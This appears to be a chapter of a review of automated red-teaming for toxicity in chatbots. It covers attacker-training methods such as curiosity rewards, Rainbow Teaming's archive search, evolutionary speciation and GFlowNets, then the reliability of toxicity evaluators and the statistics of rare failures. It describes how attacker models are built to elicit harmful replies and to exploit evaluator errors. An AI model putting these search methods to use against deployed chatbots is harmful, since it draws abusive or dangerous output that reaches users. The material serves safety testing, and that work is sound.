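In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) suggest two reasons why the attacker got stuck on invisibility. First, reinforcement learning makes a successful question more probable each time it works, until the attacker writes little else. Second, the reward includes no bonus for asking a new question instead of repeating an old one. The KL penalty only keeps the attacker close to its starting model, which may not be good at finding failures.

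Their solution adds two kinds of term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(y) - \beta D_{KL} - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\right]$$

$R(y)$ is the toxicity score and $\beta D_{KL}$ is the familiar penalty. The term with $\log \pi(x)$ rewards the attacker for being less predictable. The two $B_i$ terms reward novelty. One compares the wording of a question with that of every question the attacker has written so far. The other compares their meanings, using a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each term counts.

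In an invented example, the first question about invisibility scores 0.9 for toxicity and has no penalty for repetition. By the five-hundredth version, the penalty for similarity is so large that a new question scoring only 0.6 for toxicity gets a higher total score, so the attacker moves on to new questions.

Hong and colleagues tested this on small models. Against GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that continues a text, the curious attacker drew about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning, with much more varied test cases. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it did better on both toxicity and variety, presumably because failures were harder to find and exploring helped. Simpler remedies did not match it. A stronger KL penalty gave more variety but fewer toxic replies, and raising the attacker's temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 gave less variety than the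 novelty rewards did.

They also attacked Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained heavily to avoid toxic text and which had produced none on a fixed set of test prompts. The curious attacker, a model about one fiftieth of its size, found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies, according to a classifier. The four examples in the main part of the paper are odd, though. In one, the chatbot declines to describe playing college football because football is "not a real or possible activity". In another, it tells the user that they can't become a doctor because they are a language model, and the classifier gives this a 94 per cent chance of being toxic. These replies are silly and slightly rude, but hardly hateful. An attacker rewarded for novelty and high scores will also find new ways to fool the classifier, so the 196 prompts are better treated as possible failures than as confirmed ones.

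### Keeping the best test case in every category

Another approach is to define in advance how the test cases should vary. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid, called an archive, with ten categories of harm along one side and ten styles of asking along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the best test case found so far for that combination.

The underlying algorithm, MAP-Elites, comes from research on evolutionary search. It needs ways to score a solution, assign it to a cell and alter it, according to the pseudocode in *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later paper on the same kind of search. In Rainbow Teaming, language models perform most of these steps. One round goes as follows.

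1. Pick a test case at random from the archive.
2. Pick a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose present test case is weak.
3. Have a language model rewrite the test case to fit the new cell, first for the category of harm and then for the style.
4. Discard the new version if its wording is too close to the original.
5. Send it to the target and collect the reply.
6. Have a judge model compare this reply with the one drawn by the cell's present occupant. The test case that drew the more harmful reply keeps the cell.

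Each cell in the archive has room for only one question, so a thousand variations on one good question can't take it over. The search can also adapt a question from one cell for another, since a question that works for one kind of harm often needs only small changes to work for a different kind. When Samvelyan and colleagues turned this feature off, the search did worse. They had the judge compare two replies instead of scoring each one because scores have a maximum, and once a test case reaches it, the search can't identify a better one.

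After 2,000 rounds against either of two Llama chat models from Meta, about 92 per cent of the test cases in the archive drew a reply that GPT-4 judged unsafe. The archive holds only the final winners, not all attempts, so this figure can't be compared with the 40 per cent that Perez and colleagues reached. The 92 per cent covers all the categories tested, which include crimes such as fraud alongside hate and self-harm.

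The researchers also tested the method without the similarity check in step 4. The success rate rose from 92 to 99 per cent, but the Self-BLEU score rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the same few strong prompts, lightly edited, had spread into many cells. Labelling test cases with 100 different categories evidently doesn't make them different. The check lowers the success rate by seven points but makes the collection much more varied, which seems worthwhile for anybody who wants to learn about the chatbot.

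An archive of test cases built for one chatbot may be of little use for another. On average, about half of the test cases transferred, but the rate varied widely. Of those found on Llama 2, 64 per cent also worked on a model from Mistral, while only 1 per cent of those found on the Mistral model worked on Llama 2. Developers therefore have reason to run the search on the version they intend to release.

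A grid also misses any category that nobody thought to include. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), OpenAI's researchers had a language model propose the goals as well. The first step generates many different attack goals, using methods such as plain sampling that give a lot of variety but little success. The second uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to achieve those goals, with a separate reward for each. Because the attacker has to meet an assigned goal, it can't earn its reward by repeating the same question, such as one about invisibility. It also sees its earlier attempts and earns more if its next one differs from them in style. The researchers report more diversity with little loss of success, but they acknowledge that the results are sensitive to how the training is set up.

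### Does evolution keep its variety?

In evolutionary search, a program scores each test prompt by the reply it draws, selects the high scorers, and has a language model alter or combine them to make new prompts. Without a safeguard, variants of a few successful prompts soon replace all the others. One remedy, borrowed from biology, is to divide the prompts into species, which are groups of similar prompts that compete and combine mainly with each other.

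Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, tested whether this works by comparing five versions. Four grouped prompts into species, each combining one of two measures of similarity with one of two ways of forming species. The measures were whether prompts have similar meanings and whether each implies the other. One way of forming species gathers prompts around a leader, the highest scorer nearby. The other links neighbours in chains, so two quite different prompts can end up in the same species if enough others lie between them. The fifth version had no species. Each version had ten runs, and every run began with the same 50 prompts and evaluated 2,000. Llama 3.1 8B was both attacker and target.

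| How the search forms species | Species at the end (median) | Score of the best 50 prompts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning, around a leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Similar meaning, in chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Mutual implication, around a leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Mutual implication, in chains | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | none | 0.60 |

Chains appeared to do better than leaders, but ten runs were too few to establish this. When prompts were grouped by similar meaning, the estimated advantage was 0.05 (95 per cent interval −0.11 to 0.22). When they were grouped by mutual implication, it was 0.16, and the interval only just included zero. The number of species was a poor guide to how evenly prompts were spread or how well a version scored. The version that ended with two species had nearly all its grouped prompts in one of them, yet tied for the highest score.

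In all five versions, the best 50 prompts became more alike as the search went on. Some of this was inevitable, because the population began with exactly 50 prompts, so the first "best 50" was the whole varied starting set and any later selection would narrow it. Dividing the population into species was supposed to slow the narrowing, but neither way of forming species did so consistently. In the two-species version, 34 of the 70 highest-scoring ungrouped prompts descended from a single starting prompt about breaking into databases.

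Although the method descends from a program called ToxSearch, the score in these experiments came from the "illicit" category of OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates text for advice on wrongdoing, not for abuse. The results are therefore better evidence about how this kind of search behaves than about toxic text. A single run took around 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor, which helps explain why there were only ten runs of each kind.

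Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoRed* that methods which rewrite a set of starting prompts never produce prompts very different from the originals. They instead gave the attacker model a description of a person and had it write a harmful request from that person's point of view. A second model, trained to predict how many of six small chatbots would fail on a request, threw out weak requests or sent them back for improvement. This takes much less computation than testing every request on every chatbot.

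AutoRed's 820 requests with the top predicted score succeeded in 44 to 84 per cent of attempts against eight larger models from 2024 or earlier, of which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most resistant. Four published collections of prompts from earlier research succeeded in at most 8 per cent of attempts against any of these models. The comparison favours AutoRed because its requests had been filtered for success and the published prompts had not. Two methods that, unlike AutoRed, rewrite starting prompts also came close to its success rate or beat it on particular models. The argument for dropping starting prompts is therefore greater variety rather than greater success, and the main evidence is a plot in which AutoRed's requests lie well away from all the others.

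### Attackers that can take instructions

An attacker trained against one classifier becomes good at setting off that classifier, but the developer would have to retrain it to look for anything else. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) describes an attempt to build an attacker that accepts any goal in plain English, including goals that were not in its training data.

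They began with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, suggested ways to approach the target, and produced a marking guide for a judge. During training, a successful attack scored 1, an unsuccessful one scored 0, and output with no readable attack scored −0.2.

On the goals used in training, the best version's success rate was 85 per cent, up from 34 per cent before training. On new goals it was 29 per cent, up from 21. A version trained against a different target reached 38 per cent on the new goals. A language model with a marking guide judged the familiar goals, while fixed detection programs judged the new ones, so the drop from 85 to 29 per cent may not be due only to a failure to generalise. On some new goals, no attack succeeded before or after training, because the larger model had altered the goal so much that the attacker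 was aiming at something the detector didn't look for. Many of the goals concern insecure code rather than toxic text, so neither figure is a success rate for eliciting abuse.

Training did not make the attacks more varied. The untrained model's successful attacks were, on average, slightly more diverse than those of the best trained models. Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for diversity, as Hong and colleagues had. This sometimes improved both variety and success on new goals, but it also made training unstable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. Lack of variety is still a problem, though a more manageable one than it was four years earlier with the invisible questions.

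A different kind of training attacks the problem at its root. Reinforcement learning looks for whatever earns the most. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, instead learns to produce each answer in proportion to its reward:

$$P(x) \propto R(x)$$

Suppose only two questions draw toxic replies, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. An attacker that maximises its reward will end up asking the first almost every time. One that asks questions in proportion to their rewards will keep using both, asking the first 53 per cent of the time and the second 47 per cent.

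Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, used this method at the Turkish telecoms company Turkcell to train attackers in English and Turkish. The attacker had 1.7 billion parameters, and the target, Google's Gemma 3, had 4 billion. They sent each attack five times and counted it as successful if the average toxicity score was above 0.5, a stricter test than requiring one toxic reply in five. An attacker trained only on examples succeeded 8 per cent of the time. After GFlowNet training and a final round of training on its own best attacks, it succeeded 79 per cent of the time, and its attacks were more varied. The researchers don't state which language these figures are for.

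The Turkish attackers succeeded more often than the English ones, but their attacks were less varied. When transferred to a version of Gemma three times as large, the Turkish attacks lost much of their success, while the English ones kept most of theirs. Ozcam and colleagues suggest that the lack of variety caused this, which is plausible but untested. Training with Meta's Llama Guard as the evaluator, instead of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, made the attacks more successful but less varied in Turkish and had the opposite effect in English.

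These models are small, and the team made its main Turkish training set by translating an English one. An attacker that learns from translated insults is unlikely to find those that only a Turkish speaker would think of. Still, few researchers have extended their attackers beyond English even this much. Padmakumar and colleagues, for example, trained and tested theirs only in English.

### What the evaluator can't recognise

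All of these methods depend on an automatic evaluator to identify failures. The search will miss any harm the evaluator doesn't detect, however many questions the attacker writes. Perez and colleagues point out that a hate speech classifier won't detect a dangerous falsehood.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem of missed toxic replies worse. Suppose a question leads the chatbot to encourage self-harm in a gentle voice, and the classifier scores the reply at zero. The attacker receives no reward, so training teaches it to avoid the subject. Plain sampling at least leaves the reply in the records, where a better classifier or a person could find it later.

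A developer can lower the score at which the classifier flags a reply. This catches more borderline cases but gives people more false alarms to read, and it does nothing for a harmful reply that scores zero. The attacker model also misses some failures, because some groups and subjects rarely appear in its training text and it seldom generates questions about them unless instructed to. Perez and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to make up for this. They advised developers to look at small groups of failures as well as large ones, since a fault that appears a few times in testing may be common among real users.

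## Who decides that a reply is toxic, and how reliable is the verdict?

Red-teamers use four kinds of evaluator to decide whether a reply is harmful: word lists, trained classifiers, language models with written instructions, and people. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 39 used classifiers, 35 used language-model judges, 14 used word lists and 13 used human judges. Some used more than one kind.

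The word lists in these papers contain refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and a program counts every reply without one as a successful attack. This is fast and free, but it only tests whether the chatbot refused. The list that Wan and colleagues tried has 37 phrases, including "never" and "Hello!", so if a chatbot said "Hello!" and then insulted the user, the program would count the reply as a refusal.

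The people who choose a trained classifier's categories and label its training examples determine what it counts as harmful. OpenAI's Moderation tool covers hate, harassment and self-harm, among other things, but has no category for misinformation. Meta's Llama Guard classifies text as safe or unsafe. The classifier from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, checks whether the reply is a clear example of what the request asked for.

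A language-model judge is a general model that reads the reply and a set of instructions. In the reviewed papers, one set of instructions is a single sentence asking for a harm rating from 1 to 5, while another lists 14 factors to consider. In a rubric from *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), slight informality scores 2 out of 5, a dismissive tone or subtle bias scores 3, and hate speech scores 5. A team using this rubric still has to decide whether a dismissive reply is a failure.

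Human raters need instructions too. The instructions in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) tell raters to call a comment toxic if it contains any profanity, insult, threat, personal attack or negativity about someone's identity, but the *Activation Steering* rubric counts profanity only when it is offensive.

A language model given a clear definition of toxicity can agree with people fairly well. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini a definition and rules for borderline cases. On a sample of 766 social media posts, the model's agreement with human labels was 0.72 by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Chatbot replies may be harder to judge, especially when testers have gone looking for strange ones.

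### Did the chatbot comply, and could the reply do harm?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for fake news, and it writes a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. Wan and colleagues use this example to show that evaluators mix up two questions: whether the chatbot did what it was asked, and whether the reply could cause harm. A check for refusal phrases counts the headline as a successful attack because the chatbot did not refuse, but a person may well judge it harmless.

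A chatbot can also do harm without complying with a harmful request. It may refuse the request but call the user a moron, so the attack fails but the reply is still toxic. It may also abuse a user who asked an innocent question. A list of refusal phrases is useless for judging replies to innocent questions, because it would count almost every normal answer as a successful attack.

Wan and colleagues also ran a toxic-language classifier on 1,040 replies to harmful requests. It flagged three, none of which were among the 48 that a person had labelled harmful. Most of those 48 were civil replies that gave harmful instructions. Toxicity scores and attack success rates on requests like these therefore measure different failures, abusive language and help for criminals, and a low result on one is little evidence of a low result on the other.

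Harmful instructions raise the further question of whether they would work. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tests evaluation methods on 154 replies in which a model deliberately gave a wrong answer that looked dangerous. Five existing methods counted between 57 and 96 per cent of these replies as successful attacks. The paper's own method, which checks each step by web search, still counted 42 per cent. Nobody checked separately that every reply was wrong, so some of these verdicts may be correct. On three of four public benchmarks, the new method also rejected between 22 and 51 per cent of a sample of replies that earlier evaluators had counted as successes.

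This test matters much less for hateful text. An insult doesn't have to be accurate to hurt the person who reads it.

### Eight evaluators on the same replies

Few researchers decide for themselves what counts as harm. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the evaluator model, and 23 gave none (some papers combined approaches). The borrowed definitions differ. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compared four well-known red-teaming datasets and found that one defines harm by people's preferences between replies and another by whether the reply violates the model's safety constraints.

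Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of evaluator matters by using different evaluators on the same replies. They took 520 harmful requests from a public dataset and used two published attack methods on two of Meta's chat models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which gave 2,080 replies. The first author labelled the 1,040 replies from one of the methods by hand. For serious requests, such as those about weapons, a reply counted as harmful if it offered steps towards the goal, even if they would not quite work. For milder ones, such as requests for fake news or insults, the text had to be capable of doing harm, so obvious jokes did not count. When a chatbot agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for sauce, the author labelled the attack a failure.

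The table compares the eight evaluators with these labels. Four of them are the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions from four different papers.

| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Missed, of 48 | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
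| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

The evaluators made few errors relative to the 1,040 replies because most of the replies were easy to judge. None of the eight evaluators flagged 918 of them, and all eight flagged ten. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful replies. An evaluator that never flagged anything would have been right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for OpenAI's tool. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator when most replies are harmless.

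The HarmBench classifier and OpenAI Moderation gave opposite results on whether Llama 2 or Llama 3 was easier to attack. Llama 2 was more than twice as easy to attack according to the HarmBench classifier, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Llama 3 was easier to attack according to OpenAI Moderation, and that difference was significant. The human labels show little difference between the two chatbots. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful replies, nearly all of them fake news, fake reviews and similar content. OpenAI Moderation, which read each reply without the request, flagged 34 harmless replies from Llama 3, of which 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and weapons.

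The success rate also depends on the cutoff score for counting a reply as harmful. When GPT-4o rated replies from 1 to 5 and a score of 3 counted as harmful, the success rate was 4.6 per cent. When only a 5 counted, as in some published work, it was 1.3 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 10, moving the cutoff changed the rate only from 5.6 to 6.2 per cent, because GPT-4o gave most replies a score near one end or the other.

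All eight evaluators rated the second attack method as far stronger, putting its success rate between 66 and 97 per cent. Almost any evaluator can detect a difference that large, but differences of a few points may come from the evaluator.

The study's main limit is that one person did all the labelling, using a rule written after a practice round. Wan and colleagues treat these labels as a reference point rather than the truth, and note that an annotator may be unable to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false. They labelled none of the replies from the stronger attack. The requests were all in English and came from one dataset, and both target models are old. GPT-4o was the only judge model, and its four sets of instructions differ in several ways, so the last set's better agreement can't be attributed to its criteria alone. Llama Guard ran without its usual list of hazard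 categories. The review covered only major-conference papers that call their work red-teaming.

The study is also indirect evidence about abuse, because the harmful replies were mostly instructions. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered more direct evidence by running two toxicity detectors on conversations that users of five commercial chatbots had shared publicly. Detoxify, an open classifier, flagged 6.4 per cent of replies from Anthropic's Claude and 3.7 per cent of those from xAI's Grok. OpenAI Moderation flagged 3.1 per cent of Claude's and 6.3 per cent of Grok's. The detectors therefore disagreed about which chatbot was the most toxic. The Claude sample was small (946 conversations, compared with over 100,000 for ChatGPT), and the researchers report no human check of the flagged replies, so neither ranking deserves much trust.

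### Why most alarms can be false

Take an invented example. A chatbot gives a million replies, of which 1,000 are toxic. The evaluator catches 80 per cent of the toxic ones and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 800 toxic replies and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7 per cent of its 10,790 alarms are right. In general, the share of alarms that are right, called precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\,p}{t\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

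where $p$ is the share of replies that are toxic, $t$ is the share of toxic replies that the evaluator catches and $f$ is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags.

The same evaluator seems much better when toxic replies are common. If its makers test it on 10,000 replies, half of them toxic, it will flag 4,000 toxic replies and 50 harmless ones, so 99 per cent of the replies it flags will be toxic. Precision on a balanced test set therefore doesn't show how precise the evaluator will be on ordinary conversations, where toxic replies are rarer.

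Detectors can have low precision in practice, meaning that many of the comments they flag are not toxic. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) tested detectors on comments from player communities for otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. In one comparison, only 37 per cent of the comments that Perspective API flagged were toxic, although its overall accuracy was 85 per cent. OpenAI's tool had a precision of 41 per cent and caught only 12 per cent of the toxic comments. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model used as a judge, had a precision of 84 per cent and caught 80 per cent of the toxic comments.

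Red-teaming also makes false alarms more likely because the search can find the evaluator's mistakes. Some methods send up to 10,000 variations of one request and keep whatever the evaluator scores as most harmful. If the evaluator wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a search of 10,000 variations will produce about ten false successes even from a chatbot that never fails.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how reliable automatic judges are. The researchers attacked four open models, kept only the replies that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 (22 per cent) were harmful, though it prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round. On these replies, four other judges did only slightly better on average than chance. The test was unusually hard because the first judge had already removed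 the obvious refusals, so the result doesn't show how well the judges do on all replies. It does suggest that people should read the flagged replies before anybody publishes a success rate.

A poor evaluator can still save a team a lot of reading. In the invented example, a team that reads only the 10,790 flagged replies will find 800 of the 1,000 toxic ones. It can skip the other 989,210 replies if it accepts missing 200 toxic ones. Reporting the flagged share, 1.08 per cent, as the chatbot's toxicity rate would be a mistake, because the true rate is 0.1 per cent.

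### When can two success rates be compared?

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and her colleagues at Microsoft argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that do not measure the same thing. For a fair comparison, they say, the two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each test must measure its quantity accurately.

One published comparison that fails the first condition reported success rates on a Llama 2 model of 89 per cent for a new attack method and 31 per cent for an older one. But the researchers collected 392 replies to each request for the new method and judged the one that looked most harmful, while for the older method they judged a single reply. A request that has a 1 per cent chance of drawing a harmful reply on each try would draw at least one in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time. The Microsoft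 researchers liken this to comparing patients' two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

They then sent Llama 2 7B plain harmful requests with no attack method, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one harmful reply to 83 per cent of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods, with about 50 tries per request, had reached 88 per cent on the same model, and most of the others were below 60 per cent. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the comparison is rough. Even so, anyone who claims that an attack method works should first show that it beats repeating the plain request.

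Accurate measurement, the second condition, depends partly on the requests. One of the earlier study's 160 supposedly harmful requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, the Microsoft researchers judged that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were fine. A chatbot that helpfully answers such requests gets a high attack success rate.

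The evaluator can also make more mistakes on one chatbot than on another. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate for single replies, the rate that a test will report on average is

$$\text{reported rate} = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

with $t$ and $f$ as before. Suppose two chatbots both fail half the time. On the first one's replies, the evaluator catches 76 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the rest, so it reports a success rate of 46 per cent. On the second one's replies the figures are 90 and 30 per cent, and it reports 60. The evaluator is right 80 per cent of the time on both, yet the second chatbot looks clearly worse. This can happen with real products. Other researchers noticed that Claude 2.1 had a particular way of responding safely that their judges often mistook for harm, which rarely happened with other models.

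A team that knows the two error rates can turn the formula round to correct its result:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{t - f}$$

In the earlier example of a million replies, this correction turns the reported 1.08 per cent back into the true 0.1 per cent. But when toxic replies are rare, the result is very sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the team thought the evaluator wrongly flagged 0.9 per cent of harmless replies when it actually flagged 1 per cent, it would calculate a toxic rate of 0.23 per cent, more than double the true figure. To measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough, people would have to label many thousands of harmless replies.

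To make studies comparable, the Microsoft researchers want teams to define what they are measuring, count successes the same way, check that the requests really deserve refusal, and report the evaluator's errors separately for each chatbot and attack method. Wan and colleagues would also report the judge's instructions, the model version and the cutoff, and they suggest repeating the comparison with a second evaluator. Few studies report all of this with their success rates. A reader should at least look for the number of tries behind each success and whether people checked the flagged replies.

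A developer can still use red-teaming to find faults. If a person has confirmed that a chatbot told a user to starve herself, the developer should fix the fault, whatever the success rate was.

### What the loss of Perspective API does to comparisons over time

A team can compare this year's chatbot with last year's only if the evaluator has stayed the same. Many researchers have used Perspective API to evaluate text for toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it, partly because of its reputation in academic research. The tool closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw says there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind, and it will not help users move to another.

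Jigsaw retrained the tool from time to time, often without announcing the change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentence openings more than two years after they were first scored. The number rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. They also rescored the same outputs from 37 models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that was only about six months old. This changed 24 positions in the toxicity ranking, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

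Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a long reply that turned abusive after that point could get a low toxicity score. It gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80 per cent of readers would find the text toxic, or that it is twice as bad as a text scoring 0.4. Some developers used Perspective both to remove toxic text from their training data and to grade the finished model, so they could not tell from the grade what the tool had wrongly removed, which was disproportionately text by or about minorities.

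Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to rescore old output whenever they compared it with new output. This won't be possible with Perspective after it closes, so a developer who has Perspective scores for a chatbot from 2024 won't be able to put a chatbot from 2027 on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have published the tool's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a replacement on the same texts and compare its scores with Perspective's, but the archive has no scores for replies written later.

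The replacements also have problems. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw published, so its definition of toxicity is much the same as Perspective's, and it covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI can change the model behind its Moderation tool without changing the tool's name. Llama Guard and similar models let testers write their own definition of harm. This suits a team with a clear criterion, but the results then depend on who wrote the definition. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise a classifier that anyone can download in a fixed version. A team that keeps its own copy of the classifier and the replies it has already scored can at least use the same evaluator on next year's chatbot.

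## How can a small test estimate the rarest failures of a large deployment?

A developer can test a chatbot on a few thousand inputs, but its users may send millions. Even with a perfect evaluator, such a small test would miss most of the rarest failures. The easiest way to see more of them is to collect many replies to each input and look at the worst one.

### The worst of 25 replies

Gehman and colleagues did this in 2020 with the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts. They scored all 25 continuations of each opening with Perspective API and kept the highest score. The average of these highest scores is the expected maximum toxicity:

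$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{1\le j\le 25} s_{ij}$$

where $N$ is the number of openings and $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ of opening $i$. They also reported the toxicity probability, which is the share of openings with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more:

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_{1\le j\le 25} s_{ij} \ge 0.5\right]$$

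The bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose one model scores 0.2 for toxicity on each of 25 continuations, and another scores 0.1 on 24 of them and 0.9 on the last. The second model has the lower average, 0.13 against 0.20, but its maximum is 0.9, and it is the only one that produced abusive text.

For the five models in the 2020 study, expected maximum toxicity was between 0.71 and 0.78 after toxic openings and between 0.49 and 0.58 after non-toxic ones. GPT-3 had over a thousand times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 in the study, but the two models' scores were almost identical. A model that had learned to write in the style of Wikipedia scored only slightly lower than the rest.

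Both measures rise with the number of tries. When Gehman and colleagues gave the models no opening, the expected maximum passed 0.5 within 100 continuations for all five models and 0.9 within 1,000 for most of them.

A toxicity probability also doesn't show how the risk is spread across openings. If it is 50 per cent, every opening might have a 2.7 per cent chance of a toxic continuation on each try, or half the openings might produce toxic text every time and the other half never. To distinguish these cases, a tester has to estimate a separate rate for each opening.

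### How much the choice of prompts matters

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) came closer to this in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, drawing 100 continuations for each of the first 1,000 openings in the same dataset. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a small open model, OLMo 2 1B. Most openings never led to toxic text, and only 0.6 per cent of OLMo's continuations were toxic. At that rate, 25 tries would produce toxic text for at most about 14 per cent of openings, compared with 44 to 60 per cent for non-toxic openings in 2020. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different classifiers. Chat training may not explain the improvement, since the paper links to the raw versions of both models.

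The remaining risk was concentrated in a few unfinished sentences. One about Donald Trump drew toxic text from Llama in 27 of 100 tries but from OLMo in only three, while one about Hillary Clinton drew it from both models in 19. Another drew toxic text from Llama nine times in 100, but hiding any one of several words cut that to two or fewer.

Nastier prompts still produce much more toxic replies. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, gave four small open chat models prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written sentences that includes many veiled insults. Perspective API rated between 33.7 and 39.5 per cent of the replies toxic, depending on the model, and each model's worst reply scored at least 0.94. The measured toxicity rate of small open models can therefore be well under 1 per cent or close to 40 per cent, depending on the tester's prompts. Neither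 figure is the rate ordinary users would see unless they typed the same prompts.

### What a test with no failures can prove

Suppose a chatbot gives a toxic reply once in 100,000 times. A test of 1,000 replies has about a 1 per cent chance of including one. A million replies to users will include about ten, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000.

A tester who sees no failures can still calculate how high the true rate might be. If the rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

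$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it comes from medicine, where a small trial may find no cases of a rare side effect. Kaur (2026) applies it to red-teaming in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a chatbot has no failures on 520 prompts, the size of the popular AdvBench set, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

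Kaur also calculated how often a test would find nothing at various true failure rates:

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, still sees some value in small tests. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a repair has halved a failure rate of 1 per cent. A run of 520 tests with no failures is about 14 times as likely with a repair that worked as with one that did nothing, so it is strong evidence that the repair worked. If the original rate was 0.1 per cent, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely, and the developer learns almost nothing.

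These calculations assume that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. Many test sets contain families of prompts built from one template, and a chatbot that handles one member of a family well will probably handle the others well too. The standard correction divides the number of tests by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the size of a family and $\rho$ measures how closely its results agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. With families of 25 and a $\rho$ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153. The upper limit then rises to roughly 2 per cent.

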